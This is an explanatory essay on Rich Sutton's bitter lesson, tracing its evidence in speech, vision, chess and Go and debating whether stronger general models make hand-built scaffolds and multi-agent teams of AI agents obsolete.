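# Rich Sutton's bitter lesson and whether general models make specialised agent systems obsolete

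## What Sutton argued and how the argument reached AI agents

The computer scientist Rich Sutton set out the bitter lesson in a short essay in March 2019. He argued that in artificial intelligence research, general methods, which work across domains and improve with more computation, eventually beat systems into which researchers have built their own knowledge of a problem. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, is a founder of modern reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, making rewarded behaviour more likely. Engineers have recently applied his argument to AI agents, which barely existed when he wrote, and particularly to teams of agents with roles designed by people. Engineers disagree about whether a stronger general model makes such designs pointless.

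### The essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the exponential fall in the price of computation over recent decades. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the best-known part of that trend. Within a single research project, the available computing power looks roughly fixed, so a researcher who wants a better result has little to work with except knowledge of the domain, such as which sounds a language contains or why a chess king needs shelter. Building that knowledge into the system helps at first. But over a period slightly longer than the project, far more computation becomes available. The hand-built system makes poor use of it and its progress levels off, and a rival that relies on search or learning overtakes it.

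Search means trying many possible continuations and comparing where they lead. Learning means adjusting a program's internal numbers from data or experience. Sutton singles out these two because they seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

Sutton also argues against building researchers' insights into AI systems because the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and simple theories of space, objects or symmetry will always leave out most of that complexity. He concludes that people should build in only the methods for finding good approximations and let the machine find them. The lesson is bitter because the successful approach uses so little of what researchers understood about their subject.

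### Speech, vision, chess and Go

Speech recognition is one of four histories Sutton uses to support the argument. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with some probability of producing a given sound and of passing to the next state. These statistical systems did much more computation and, in Sutton's account, won. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate language processing as a whole. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge data sets, later improved speech recognition further while relying even less on human knowledge.

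Early vision programs looked for edges or for simple solids that Sutton calls generalized cylinders, or computed SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing distinctive patches of an image. Neural networks that learn from images replaced all of these. Sutton writes that people now build in only convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and certain invariances. These are also knowledge about images, so the hand-built part of vision systems has shrunk a great deal but not disappeared. The physicist Michael Nielsen observes in his notes on the essay that the best image-recognition networks have typically used quite a number of image-specific ideas.

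Chess is Sutton's first example and the one that fits his argument least neatly. He says that massive, deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had worked on the special structure of the game. Search speed did grow enormously. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that Deep Thought, the ancestor of IBM's Deep Blue, searched about 700,000 positions per second. Deep Thought first beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988. The version of Deep Blue that lost to Kasparov in 1996 searched 50 to 100 million positions per second, and the version that won the 1997 rematch by 3.5 to 2.5 averaged 126 million on its longer searches. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, estimated that a buyer willing to pay could have a machine over a hundred times faster without any improvement in the chips.

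But Deep Blue also relied on a great deal of chess knowledge. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, and its builders created and tuned most of the features and their weights by hand. Grandmasters wrote its opening book of about 4,000 positions. Between the two matches, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they judged the search acceptable and spent most of their time on the evaluation function, which scores positions. By their account, one rule about rooks behind a pawn that can capture another pawn was critical in the second game of the rematch. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid, which seems right. Deep Blue is good evidence that large-scale search was necessary, but it gives little reason to think expert knowledge had become useless.

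Computers took another twenty years to beat the best Go players. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had managed to write down successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn them. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that went on to beat the champion Lee Sedol. One of its neural networks proposed moves and another estimated who was winning. Both had their origins in human play. The move-proposing network first learned to imitate expert games, then improved by playing against itself.

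DeepMind next removed human games from the training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The program was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The team also ran a comparison that comes as close as anything in this history to measuring the pattern Sutton described. They trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves. It started out stronger and remained better at predicting what a professional would play, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours. People still contributed ideas. Two changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.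 Those changes improved how the network learned and contained very little knowledge of Go.

The last step was an algorithm that was not specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its chess opponent was Stockfish, then a world-champion program of the traditional kind. Stockfish scored each position by adding up weighted handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. It searched about 70 million positions per second, using many chess-specific rules to decide which lines of play to skip. AlphaZero replaced the handcrafted features with a network trained to predict the moves its search would end up preferring and the final outcome of the game. These predictions guided a search of only 80,000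 positions per second. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the practice games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the other 72.

DeepMind used the same general method to train a separate AlphaZero for each game, so each finished player was a specialist that could play only one. Much of the later argument about agents instead concerns a single general model that does every job, and AlphaZero's success does not settle whether that works. Hand-built chess engines also survived. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) recounts how Stockfish's developers borrowed the idea of a learned evaluation, put a very small network inside their own efficient search and retook the lead.

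That essay also points out that all four of Sutton's fields have a goal that is easy to measure, such as winning a game, transcribing speech correctly or labelling a picture correctly. Sutton chose these cases, and Nielsen offers counterexamples. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as an operating system, and better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large integers than faster chips have.

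### When the curves cross

To illustrate the argument, suppose a hand-built system scores 50 on a test and never improves. A general system scores 30 today and gains 5 points each time its computation doubles. After four doublings, or sixteen times the computation, both score 50, and with further doublings the general system leads.

If the hand-built system also gains 5 points per doubling, it scores 70 against 50 after four doublings, and the general system always stays 20 points behind. If the general system gains *g* points per doubling and the hand-built one gains *h*, they meet after 20 / (*g* − *h*) doublings, provided that *g* is larger than *h*. With *g* at 5 and *h* at 3, they meet after ten doublings, which is about a thousandfold increase in computation. A hand-built product could be profitable for a long time before then.

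Falling prices are therefore not enough to support Sutton's conclusion. He also needs the premise that built-in knowledge gets in the way of scaling, which he asserts from experience. He concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to use more computation.

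Chess engineers ran into this conflict and found a way round it. The evaluation hardware of Deep Thought 2, the prototype for Deep Blue, could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, which greatly raise the chance of a draw. Its builders patched the gap in software. Campbell and colleagues report that the patch slowed the whole machine and caused odd behaviour in the search, the kind of problems Sutton has in mind, but the builders kept it because the missing knowledge mattered too much. In Deep Blue they moved the evaluation into silicon, where it took a fixed time however many features it used, and this removed most of the problems. Stockfish and AlphaZero in 2017 fall between the two versions of the invented example. Both played better with more time per move, and AlphaZero gained more from the extra time.

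### A pattern, a piece of advice and a forecast

People who cite the essay often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. One is the historical claim that general methods overtook systems full of expert knowledge in certain fields. The record supports this claim, with the reservations above about Deep Blue and the choice of cases.

Sutton advises researchers to focus on search and learning and to stop building their own knowledge into their systems. This advice follows from the history only if the trend in computation continues and the researcher can wait. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and Nielsen objects that the word could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach, run on the computers of 1997, would have lost heavily to Deep Blue. If so, a team that wanted to beat Kasparov that year was right to hire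 grandmasters. Nielsen expects the slowing of Moore's law to weaken the lesson gradually, although he thinks computation per dollar could still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades. He would keep the lesson as a rule of thumb and check it case by case.

The most recent claim, and the one most open to challenge, is the forecast that the software a company now builds by hand around an AI model will lose its value when a better model comes out. The forecast has to include roughly when that model will arrive and at what price, as well as the direction of change, because a product has to justify its cost in the years before it is overtaken. Someone can accept Sutton's history in full and still reject the forecast for a given product.

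### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. It reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. A tool is an outside program the model can call, such as a search engine, code interpreter or proof checker. An agent is a language model running in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and continuing until the task is done.

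Suppose someone wants a ten-page research report on how coastal cities pay for flood defences. A single-agent system gives the whole job to one model instance, which searches, reads, revises its outline, searches again and writes in one continuous loop. A multi-agent system uses several instances, at least some of which read what others wrote. Typically, a planner splits the question into sections, a searcher finds sources for each section, and a writer turns the searcher's notes into prose. All three may be copies of the same model with different instructions. A planner that also hands out the parts and combines the results is called an orchestrator, and the agents under it are called subagents.

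The scaffold, or harness, is what people write around the model to control what it sees and does, such as the planner's instructions, the code that passes the outline to the searcher, and the rule that the writer waits until the search is over. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, describes an agent as a model plus a harness of prompts, tools, memory and control logic, and separates general scaffolding, such as file system access, from scaffolding for one kind of environment. A specialised agent system has roles, steps or component models that people designed for one kind of task. The flood-defence team is a small example, and its parts depend on one another because one agent's output can become another's input (*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, 2026). If the planner leaves out insurance, the searcher will not look for it and the writer will not cover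 it.

Three agents usually use more computation than one. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, through longer reasoning, more attempts or more agents, rather than during training. A single model can also use more of it, for example through self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and takes the most common. If the planner, searcher and writer beat a single agent but use five times as many tokens, the extra tokens may explain the win. A matched-compute comparison rules out that explanation by giving each system the same amount of a stated resource, such as tokens or steps.

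### From chess features to job descriptions

Sutton's essay does not discuss teams of AI agents. Sutton uses the word "agents" for AI programs in general, and he lists "multiple agents" among the things in the world that researchers should not try to model by hand. People apply the essay to agent teams by analogy. In this analogy, the division into planner, searcher and writer reflects somebody's idea of how a report gets written, much as Deep Blue's tables for rooks reflected somebody's idea of how to play chess. New and better models correspond to cheaper computation.

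In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, the software engineer Atharva Raykar (2025) writes that programmers who fill a folder with role descriptions and step-by-step instructions for coding agents are using what Sutton would call a "human knowledge based" method. He adds in a footnote that Sutton himself does not see language models as the best example of the lesson. Researchers who want to automate the design of agent systems describe current practice in similar terms. *BayesFlow* (2026) says that designing these systems by hand takes substantial expertise and domain knowledge. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) finds that the field still relies on trial and error and on "folk wisdom", such as the belief that more agents improve accuracy.

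The engineer Lance Martin (2025) ran into trouble like the flood-defence team's in a real project. In late 2024 he released a web research system in which one model call planned a report's sections, several workers researched and wrote them in parallel, and ordinary code joined them. He had assumed that every request divides into sections, that workers can write those sections at the same time, and that models were too unreliable to be trusted with calling tools. Within months models had become good at calling tools, but his design could not use the improvement. The reports were also disjointed. Martin rebuilt the system so that agents planned their own research, but each still wrote its own section, and the reports stayed disjointed until he moved all the writing into one final step. He kept multiple agents for gathering material. The lesson he draws comes from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI,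 who advises adding the structure that today's computation and data require and removing it later.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, used the analogy to make a forecast in One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*. In July 2025 he gave the same charting task to Manus, an agent with hundreds of lines of handwritten instructions, and to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained by rewarding good final results. Both produced a usable chart, but ChatGPT agent found better sources, and its spreadsheet version worked while the one from Manus had errors. Mollick did not claim to know which agent was better overall, but he expected ChatGPT agent to improve faster because it needed only more chips and examples, whereas Manus needed more craftsmanship. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had gone further in June 2025, predicting in an interview for Latent Space's *Scaling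 Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that scale would eventually make today's scaffolds unnecessary.

The analogy is weakest on the point that most affected the result of the invented example, because an owner can usually replace the model inside a scaffold when a better one appears. The hand-built system then improves along with the general one, and it loses its lead only if its roles and rules hold the new model back, as Martin's did. Experiments from 2026 have found both outcomes. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave a single coding agent and four elaborate harnesses the same model, hardware and time on machine-learning tasks. With the strongest models, no harness beat the single agent, a result they liken to the bitter lesson. Rodionov tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover.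 An agent with control logic written for those games stayed ahead of a general one, even when both used a newer, stronger model.

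## The case that a stronger single model replaces hand-built systems

Developers can put a better model into an old scaffold, so anyone who expects scaffolds to lose their value has to explain why the scaffold becomes a burden. Proponents argue that hand-written steps lock in decisions that training could have improved, and that information is lost when one agent hands work to another.

### Decisions that training could make

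In the flood-defence team, a person decided that the outline comes first, that searching ends before writing begins, and that the writer sees notes instead of sources. Let *s* stand for all such choices and *θ* for the model's internal numbers, which training adjusts. If *R*(*s*, *θ*) is the average quality of the reports, a company that keeps its own choices *s*₀ and trains only the model can at best reach the right-hand side of this inequality, while training that adjusts both can reach the left:

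max over *s* and *θ* of *R*(*s*, *θ*) ≥ max over *θ* of *R*(*s*₀, *θ*)

The left side can never be smaller, because *s*₀ is one of the options. But the inequality compares the best attainable results. With too little training or a poor measure of quality, a sensible *s*₀ can beat anything training finds, as hand-tuned chess evaluation did for decades.

On this view, a single model can now replace hand-built systems because training has become good enough. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the shift from agents run by outside code to "model-native" agents, in which the trained model chooses every action itself. Teaching a model to do research by imitation would require people to write out complete records of good research sessions, including every search and change of plan, which is far too expensive. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it needs only a score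 for the outcome.

A single model can then take over the jobs of planner, searcher and writer one at a time. The hand-built planner writes its outline before the system has read any sources. Sang and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1 with first moving planning into a model through large-scale reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's R1 with showing that rewards for outcomes were enough. A model trained this way can start with a rough plan, discover that many cities rely on insurance levies, and add a section about them. OpenAI's o3 learned when and how to call tools as part of its reasoning, so nobody has to specify how many searches a section needs. The searcher's notes become part of the model's context. Training can also cover what to keep there. A system called MemAct, for example, treats managing context as another tool for the model to call. The same model also does the writing, so if a paragraph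 lacks a figure, it can go back and search, which the old rule about waiting forbade.

Research products moved roughly from hand-built pipelines to trained models. Google's first Deep Research agent used an engineered pipeline to manage its searches and final report, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned o3 to learn the whole process for its version. Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the OpenAI product, defended that choice in an interview, Podchaser's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why Reinforcement Learning is the Future*. One of them said the number one lesson of machine learning is that "you get what you optimize for". A planner rewarded for tidy outlines will learn to write them, whether or not they lead to good reports.

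The argument is strongest for work with checkable answers, because training by reward depends on scoring the results. Sang and colleagues warn that rewarding outcomes on the open web may reinforce made-up claims that happened to accompany a right answer, and that insight and critical analysis are hard to score at all. Because the argument is against designing systems by hand, it would equally support a team of agents that had learned its own division of labour.

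### What a handover loses

The argument about lost information applies to any team, however its members came by their roles. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state it as a theorem. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that agents in a team would write from *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

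*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Suppose a question about a city's flood bond has four equally likely answers, and the sources contain two facts that each rule out half of the answers and together leave only one. An agent that has read the sources has two bits of information and can always answer correctly. If one agent searches and another writes from its notes, and the notes mention only one of the facts, the writer has one bit, and even a perfect writer is right only half the time.

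*C* is never worse than *M*, because an agent holding *C* could write the notes itself, ignore everything else and answer exactly as the writer would. Its best possible error rate is therefore no higher than the writer's.

*PACE* (2026) identifies two conditions for applying this to real systems: the total reasoning-token budget stays constant, and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. Tran and Kiela include the second condition in their mathematics. If the agent can use only a damaged version of *C*, the inequality no longer guarantees that it outperforms a reader of good notes. They predict that teams catch up as the damage increases. With equal budgets, the single agent mostly did better in their experiments on questions that require joining several facts.

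The theorem is also less decisive than it looks, because it concerns the information an ideal reader could extract with unlimited effort. A model derives its chain of reasoning from the material in front of it, so by the same inequality the reasoning adds no information about the answer. Reasoning still helps a great deal, because it puts what the model already has into a form it can use. A good summary from another agent might help for the same reason. The theorem does not apply if three searchers read three hundred documents that no single context could hold, because their notes are then not a function of *C*.

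### Cognition's advice against teams

The best-known practical version of the argument is "Don't Build Multi-Agents", an essay published in June 2025 by Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In its main example, as summarised by the reference page *Cognition / Devin*, an orchestrator splits the job of building a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One misreads its part and produces a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The other produces a bird that does not look like a game asset, and the orchestrator has to combine the two mistaken results.

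Yan's first principle is that agents should share full records of their work, including the files they read and the questions they asked, instead of short messages. In a conversation published as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he compared passing short messages to a game of telephone. Copying the user's original request to every subagent does not solve the problem, because the main agent has usually learned and decided a good deal since receiving it.

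His second principle concerns a failure that sharing everything at the start cannot prevent. Every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down. Two subagents building parts of the same interface may have identical instructions and background and still choose different visual styles and component libraries. Either subagent's choices would have been fine, but the two parts do not fit together. This failure comes from working at the same time without seeing each other's choices, and has little to do with information theory.

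Yan therefore recommended a single agent working through the task in sequence. He acknowledged that a long task eventually overflows the context window. Cognition trained a smaller model to compress the history into key events and decisions, but he warned that this was hard to do well. He also accepted a limited use of subagents, as in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time, its subagents only answered questions, which kept their reading out of the main agent's context, and the main agent made all the changes.

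Yan expected teams of agents to become reliable as single agents got better at communicating. He told his interviewer that working with others takes a lot of intelligence, because an engineer has to keep track of what a colleague knows and needs to hear. A stronger model would therefore remove his main objection to teams. People often cite his essay to support nearly the opposite forecast, that more intelligent models will make teams pointless.

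### One agent in the limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for over two decades, made a more sweeping claim in 2025: "In the limit, there is zero alpha for multiple agents over one agent". Alpha is investors' slang for an edge over the market. He said this holds for every task and concluded that the bitter lesson applies fully to multi-agent frameworks. He argued that their builders hard-code things that stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network during training, could build better into a single agent. He acknowledged that a team of agents can win by using more computation than its rival.

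The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that this is one of many things that are true in the limit but false in practice. He accepted a weaker version, that the better the agents are relative to the task, the more unified a solution you want.

A single agent with unlimited context and time can simulate a team by playing each member in turn. It writes the planner's outline, follows the searcher's instructions and then the writer's, and produces the same report. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves a version of this for teams built from copies of one model. At each step, the single agent gets the same instructions and visible history that the next team member would have received. Because the model is also the same, each possible reply is as likely as it would be in the team, and by induction so is every complete transcript. The proof assumes that tools respond predictably,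 that the choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that both versions handle randomness in the same way.

The single agent may also save money. Suppose the planner reads 2,000 tokens, the searcher reads those plus 8,000 more, and the writer reads all 10,000 plus another 20,000. Three separate instances process 2,000, 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, or 42,000 in total, while one instance that stores its earlier computation processes 30,000. The saving disappears when the agents' contexts have nothing in common. The single agent also cannot reproduce teams of different models, because one model cannot reuse another's stored computation.

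But a team can also simulate a single agent by giving the entire job to one member and ignoring whatever the others write. Let *V*₁ be the best result a single agent can achieve and *V*ₙ the best a team can achieve. If one agent can simulate any team, then *V*₁ ≥ *V*ₙ, and if a team can act as one agent, then *V*ₙ ≥ *V*₁. With no limits on either side, both hold, so the two are equal.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) considers a team whose members each observe part of the world and share one reward. If sending messages doesn't reduce that reward, no policy does better than sharing every observation, because fully informed members can still take any action they would have taken after silence or a lie. The team can then act exactly as a single agent with all the observations would, and finding the best plan is as hard as it is for one agent. If messages do reduce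 the reward, this equivalence no longer holds, and the planning problem moves into a class that computer scientists believe is much harder.

Zero alpha therefore correctly describes the limit, but it means a tie, which is no reason to prefer a single agent. In Yudkowsky's argument, only the remark about SGD favours a single agent, and that is a claim about how well training works in practice.

### What breaks the tie

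Limited context is the first practical reason to favour teams. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes how every file read and idea abandoned during a long session stays in the context window, which slows responses and raises costs. A subagent can trace how an old service handles logins and return only a paragraph to the main agent. The simulation proof does not apply here because it assumes that every team member reads the same history. A single agent would have to clear its own context to imitate an agent that starts with a fresh one.

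Teams of agents are also faster when the work divides cleanly. If sixty sources take a minute each, one agent needs an hour. Six subagents working in parallel need ten minutes, and if combining their notes takes another five, the user gets an answer in a quarter of the time for somewhat more computation. A single model that simulates the six subagents in turn produces the same notes but still takes an hour.

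Training currently favours the single agent. When one model produces the whole report, training can use a bad mark to adjust all the decisions behind it. When three separately designed agents produce it, somebody has to work out which one caused the bad mark, for example whether the planner left out insurance or the searcher missed good sources. This advantage may be temporary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that teams coordinated by clever prompts will not last, and that developers will train agents to coordinate instead. If they do, developers would still use teams of agents, but hand-written roles would become obsolete.

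### What Cognition built next

On 22 April 2026, ten months after Yan's essay, Cognition (2026) announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now included a few specific multi-agent flows. According to the summary in ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), the article Yan published with the announcement kept the rule that only one agent at a time should write, though other agents may contribute information and judgement.

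In the most surprising of the new flows, a second agent reviews Devin's code without having seen the instructions or the hours of work behind it. Cognition reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), and that about 58% of them are severe. The missing context appears to help because the reviewer has to reason backwards from the code, so it can question an insecure design that the user asked for. The reviewer also works with a short context, while Devin's is long and cluttered. Devin, which knows more about the task, then decides which criticisms to act on.

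This seems a real problem for the lost-context argument, but Cognition does not report how many of those bugs Devin would have caught by clearing its context and rereading the code itself, a comparison that would make the figures more meaningful. A single agent doing the two jobs in turn might work just as well.

In a second flow, a cheap, fast model can ask an expensive one for advice. Cognition's SWE-1.5 was too weak for the junior role because it could not judge when it needed help or what to ask. Pairing Claude and GPT models worked better, since each was stronger at different subtasks, such as debugging or writing tests. The simulation proof does not cover such mixed teams. In a third flow, a manager agent divides work among child agents, and the work may last a week and span several pull requests. This conflicts slightly with the single-writer rule, and ZenML reports that keeping the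 work coherent took more effort than Cognition expected. Cognition still dismisses free-form swarms of negotiating agents as mostly a distraction.

Between the two articles, models improved and Cognition, a prominent critic of agent teams, began using more of them. This counts against the simple forecast that better models will lead their users back to one agent. It does not refute the case against hand-built structure, because Cognition's engineers expect training to take over much of the communication they now arrange through prompts.

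### Scaffolds built to come out

Engineers who accept the forecast still have products to ship, so many have adopted Hyung Won Chung's compromise of adding structure now and removing it later. Raykar would design this structure to be especially easy to remove. The essay *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all of today's harness code, and that teams who treat that code as permanent will spend a year removing it. In one of its examples, a browser agent with a harness of about 600 lines needed to upload a file, found no function for it, wrote one and continued.

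In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, the software engineer Zmiev (2026) lists hand-built parts, the problem each one solved, and the model that made it unnecessary. By his account, GPT-5.4 could keep track of a long list of tasks without help, so separate planning modes and detailed advance specifications were no longer needed. Claude Fable 5 made good decisions but cost too much for everyday work, so people had a cheaper model do the work and consult Fable 5. Claude Opus 5.5 then made comparable decisions at a fraction of the price, which in his view ended that workflow too. He complains that engineers often adopt a workflow after the best models have made it obsolete.

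Zmiev's habit suggests a way to follow the advice. An engineer writes down which weakness each part of the scaffold makes up for, puts each part behind a switch, and runs the same tests with it on and off when a new model arrives. Martin would have found his outdated assumption about tool calling much sooner that way. In *The bitter lesson for harness builders*, an engineer who is dismantling a personal system of named agents and step sequences says the mistake to avoid is "encoding my current understanding as invariant law".

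Some parts should stay whatever the tests show. A list of permitted tools or an approval step before a payment limits the damage an agent can do, and greater capability is no obvious reason to remove it. Raykar would also keep retries and other supporting infrastructure, and would keep subagents for now because context windows have grown less reliably than other abilities. According to *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, subagents are also likely to remain where work is truly parallel or needs a separate context.

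### When waiting becomes an excuse

A believer in the single model can answer any failure by saying that the next model will fix it. In that form, the claim cannot be disproved, and it does not help someone with a deadline. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* objects that adding computation is often neither practical nor optimal for the organisation with the problem. Zmiev concedes something similar when he limits his claim to people who use the best models, since many of the old workflows still help the small models people run on their own machines.

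Someone who expects single models to replace hand-built systems could test that forecast by picking a hand-built team of agents that beats a single agent today, giving both the same model, tools and computation, and naming the model release by which the team's lead should disappear. Each new model would then run in both systems. If the lead holds or grows over several generations, the forecast is wrong for that kind of work. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* supports the forecast with a first measurement, finding a level of ability on two coding benchmarks beyond which extra agents are unlikely to help.

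The test must also define a single agent. Suppose a future model, given a programming job and no instructions about method, regularly starts a fresh copy of itself to review the code. Yudkowsky's claim that a second instance adds nothing would then have failed, even though nobody designed the reviewer by hand and a defender could still say that one model did everything.

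## The case for tools, modules and built-in knowledge

Nobody would design that reviewer by hand, but people would still design much around it, including the network, the training data, the reward and the tools the model can call. Defenders of designed systems begin their case with this point. Some of their arguments depend on prices, which change every few months, but others would hold however capable the models became.

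### Human design that moved elsewhere

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that AI's successes still depended on human ingenuity. His main example is the convolutional network, which is often cited as a success of learning. People designed its front end so that it can recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Brooks says that making a network learn this for itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. A comparison of layer sizes supports his claim. A layer that connects every pixel of a 200-by-200 image to every point of an equally large output has 1.6 billion weights to learn, compared with nine for a layer that slides one three-by-three filter across the image.

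Brooks also describes a driving network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light, an ability called colour constancy. He thinks tens of millions of training images were too few to teach the network colour constancy. Engineers could collect and label many more, but Brooks calls that "sleight of hand", because he thinks it builds in knowledge just as surely as programming a colour-constancy stage would.

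ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* extends this objection to language models. A chess program can generate its own practice games, but people have to write the text that language models train on, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Developers also choose which text to use, sometimes by checking which selection scores best on benchmarks. The essay compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. People must also decide what to reward in reinforcement learning, and the essay cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever as arguing that this stage now takes more knowledge engineering than the earlier stage of training on text.

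Sutton can accept most of this, since he mentions convolution himself. Convolution assumes that a small pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears, which is roughly true of faces, tumours and handwriting, whereas Deep Blue's rule about rooks behind a pawn is useful only in chess. Moving the human work from writing rules to designing and training networks also means less of it has to be repeated, because one network design and training recipe can serve many subjects, while a rule-writer has to start again for each.

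It can be hard to tell a broad assumption from a domain rule. Colour constancy applies to every photograph but not to sound recordings. A collection of training text contains no explicit rules, but its developers may have chosen it to suit one narrow test. A commenter on Brooks's essay suggests a more useful criterion than breadth, which is whether the built-in knowledge excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones. In the flood-defence team, the rule that every citation must point to a real page meets this criterion, but the rule that searching ends before writing begins does not, because some good reports need another search halfway through.

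### How much data it takes to outgrow an assumption

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton that data matters as well as computation. As Clark reported in *Import AI 143* (2019), Welling called the trade-off between bias and variance the most fundamental lesson of machine learning. Bias is the error that remains because a model's assumptions are wrong. Variance is the error that comes from learning from one limited set of examples instead of another. Built-in knowledge reduces variance but may add bias.

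A textbook approximation shows how this works. Suppose a model estimates *k* numbers from *n* examples, and the noise in each example has variance *σ*². Leaving aside noise that no model can predict, its average squared error is roughly

*b*² + *σ*²*k* / *n*

where *b* is the bias. Take a flexible model with 100 numbers to learn and no bias, and a constrained model with 10 numbers and a *b*² of 0.01. Let *σ*² be 1. With 900 examples, the flexible model's error is about 0.111 and the constrained model's is 0.021. They draw level at 9,000 examples. With 90,000, the flexible model's error has fallen to about 0.001, while the constrained one is stuck just above 0.01.

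If the built-in assumption is exactly true, *b* is zero and the flexible model never overtakes the model that has it built in. But the flexible model's disadvantage is only 90 / *n*, which soon becomes too small to matter as *n* grows. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes Sutskever describing most methods that stop helping at scale as "extra training data in disguise".

Image recognition has followed this pattern. The Vision Transformer, a network from 2020, dropped convolution, and its developers reported that it matched or beat leading convolutional networks when trained on sets of 14 million to 300 million images. That is a good answer to Brooks's main example, although people still chose to cut each picture into square patches. According to *Deep learning structure and innate priors*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, had earlier argued in a discussion with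 the linguist Christopher Manning that the brain has no innate convolution and doesn't need it, because it learns so well without labels. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* reports a bolder forecast by the vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann, who expects systems to stop using even explicit camera positions, which are among the best-established pieces of geometry in the field.

Welling's view has better support in physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, which simulates particles on a grid, are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and added protein folding and computer graphics to the list. He thinks the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to write as mathematics.

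Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared equivariant and ordinary networks on simulated interactions between rigid bodies, such as collisions. An equivariant network has a symmetry built in, so rotating the input rotates its prediction in the same way. The ordinary network needed more data, but it could catch up if it was also trained for long enough on transformed copies of the examples. However, the equivariant networks did better at every amount of computation tested.

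Those results concern an exact symmetry over a limited range of budgets. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) reports a result closer to the worked example, in models of turbulence too fine for a simulation's grid to resolve. Built-in symmetry helps most when data and parameters are scarce and matters less when both are very large, but researchers in that field usually work with far less of both.

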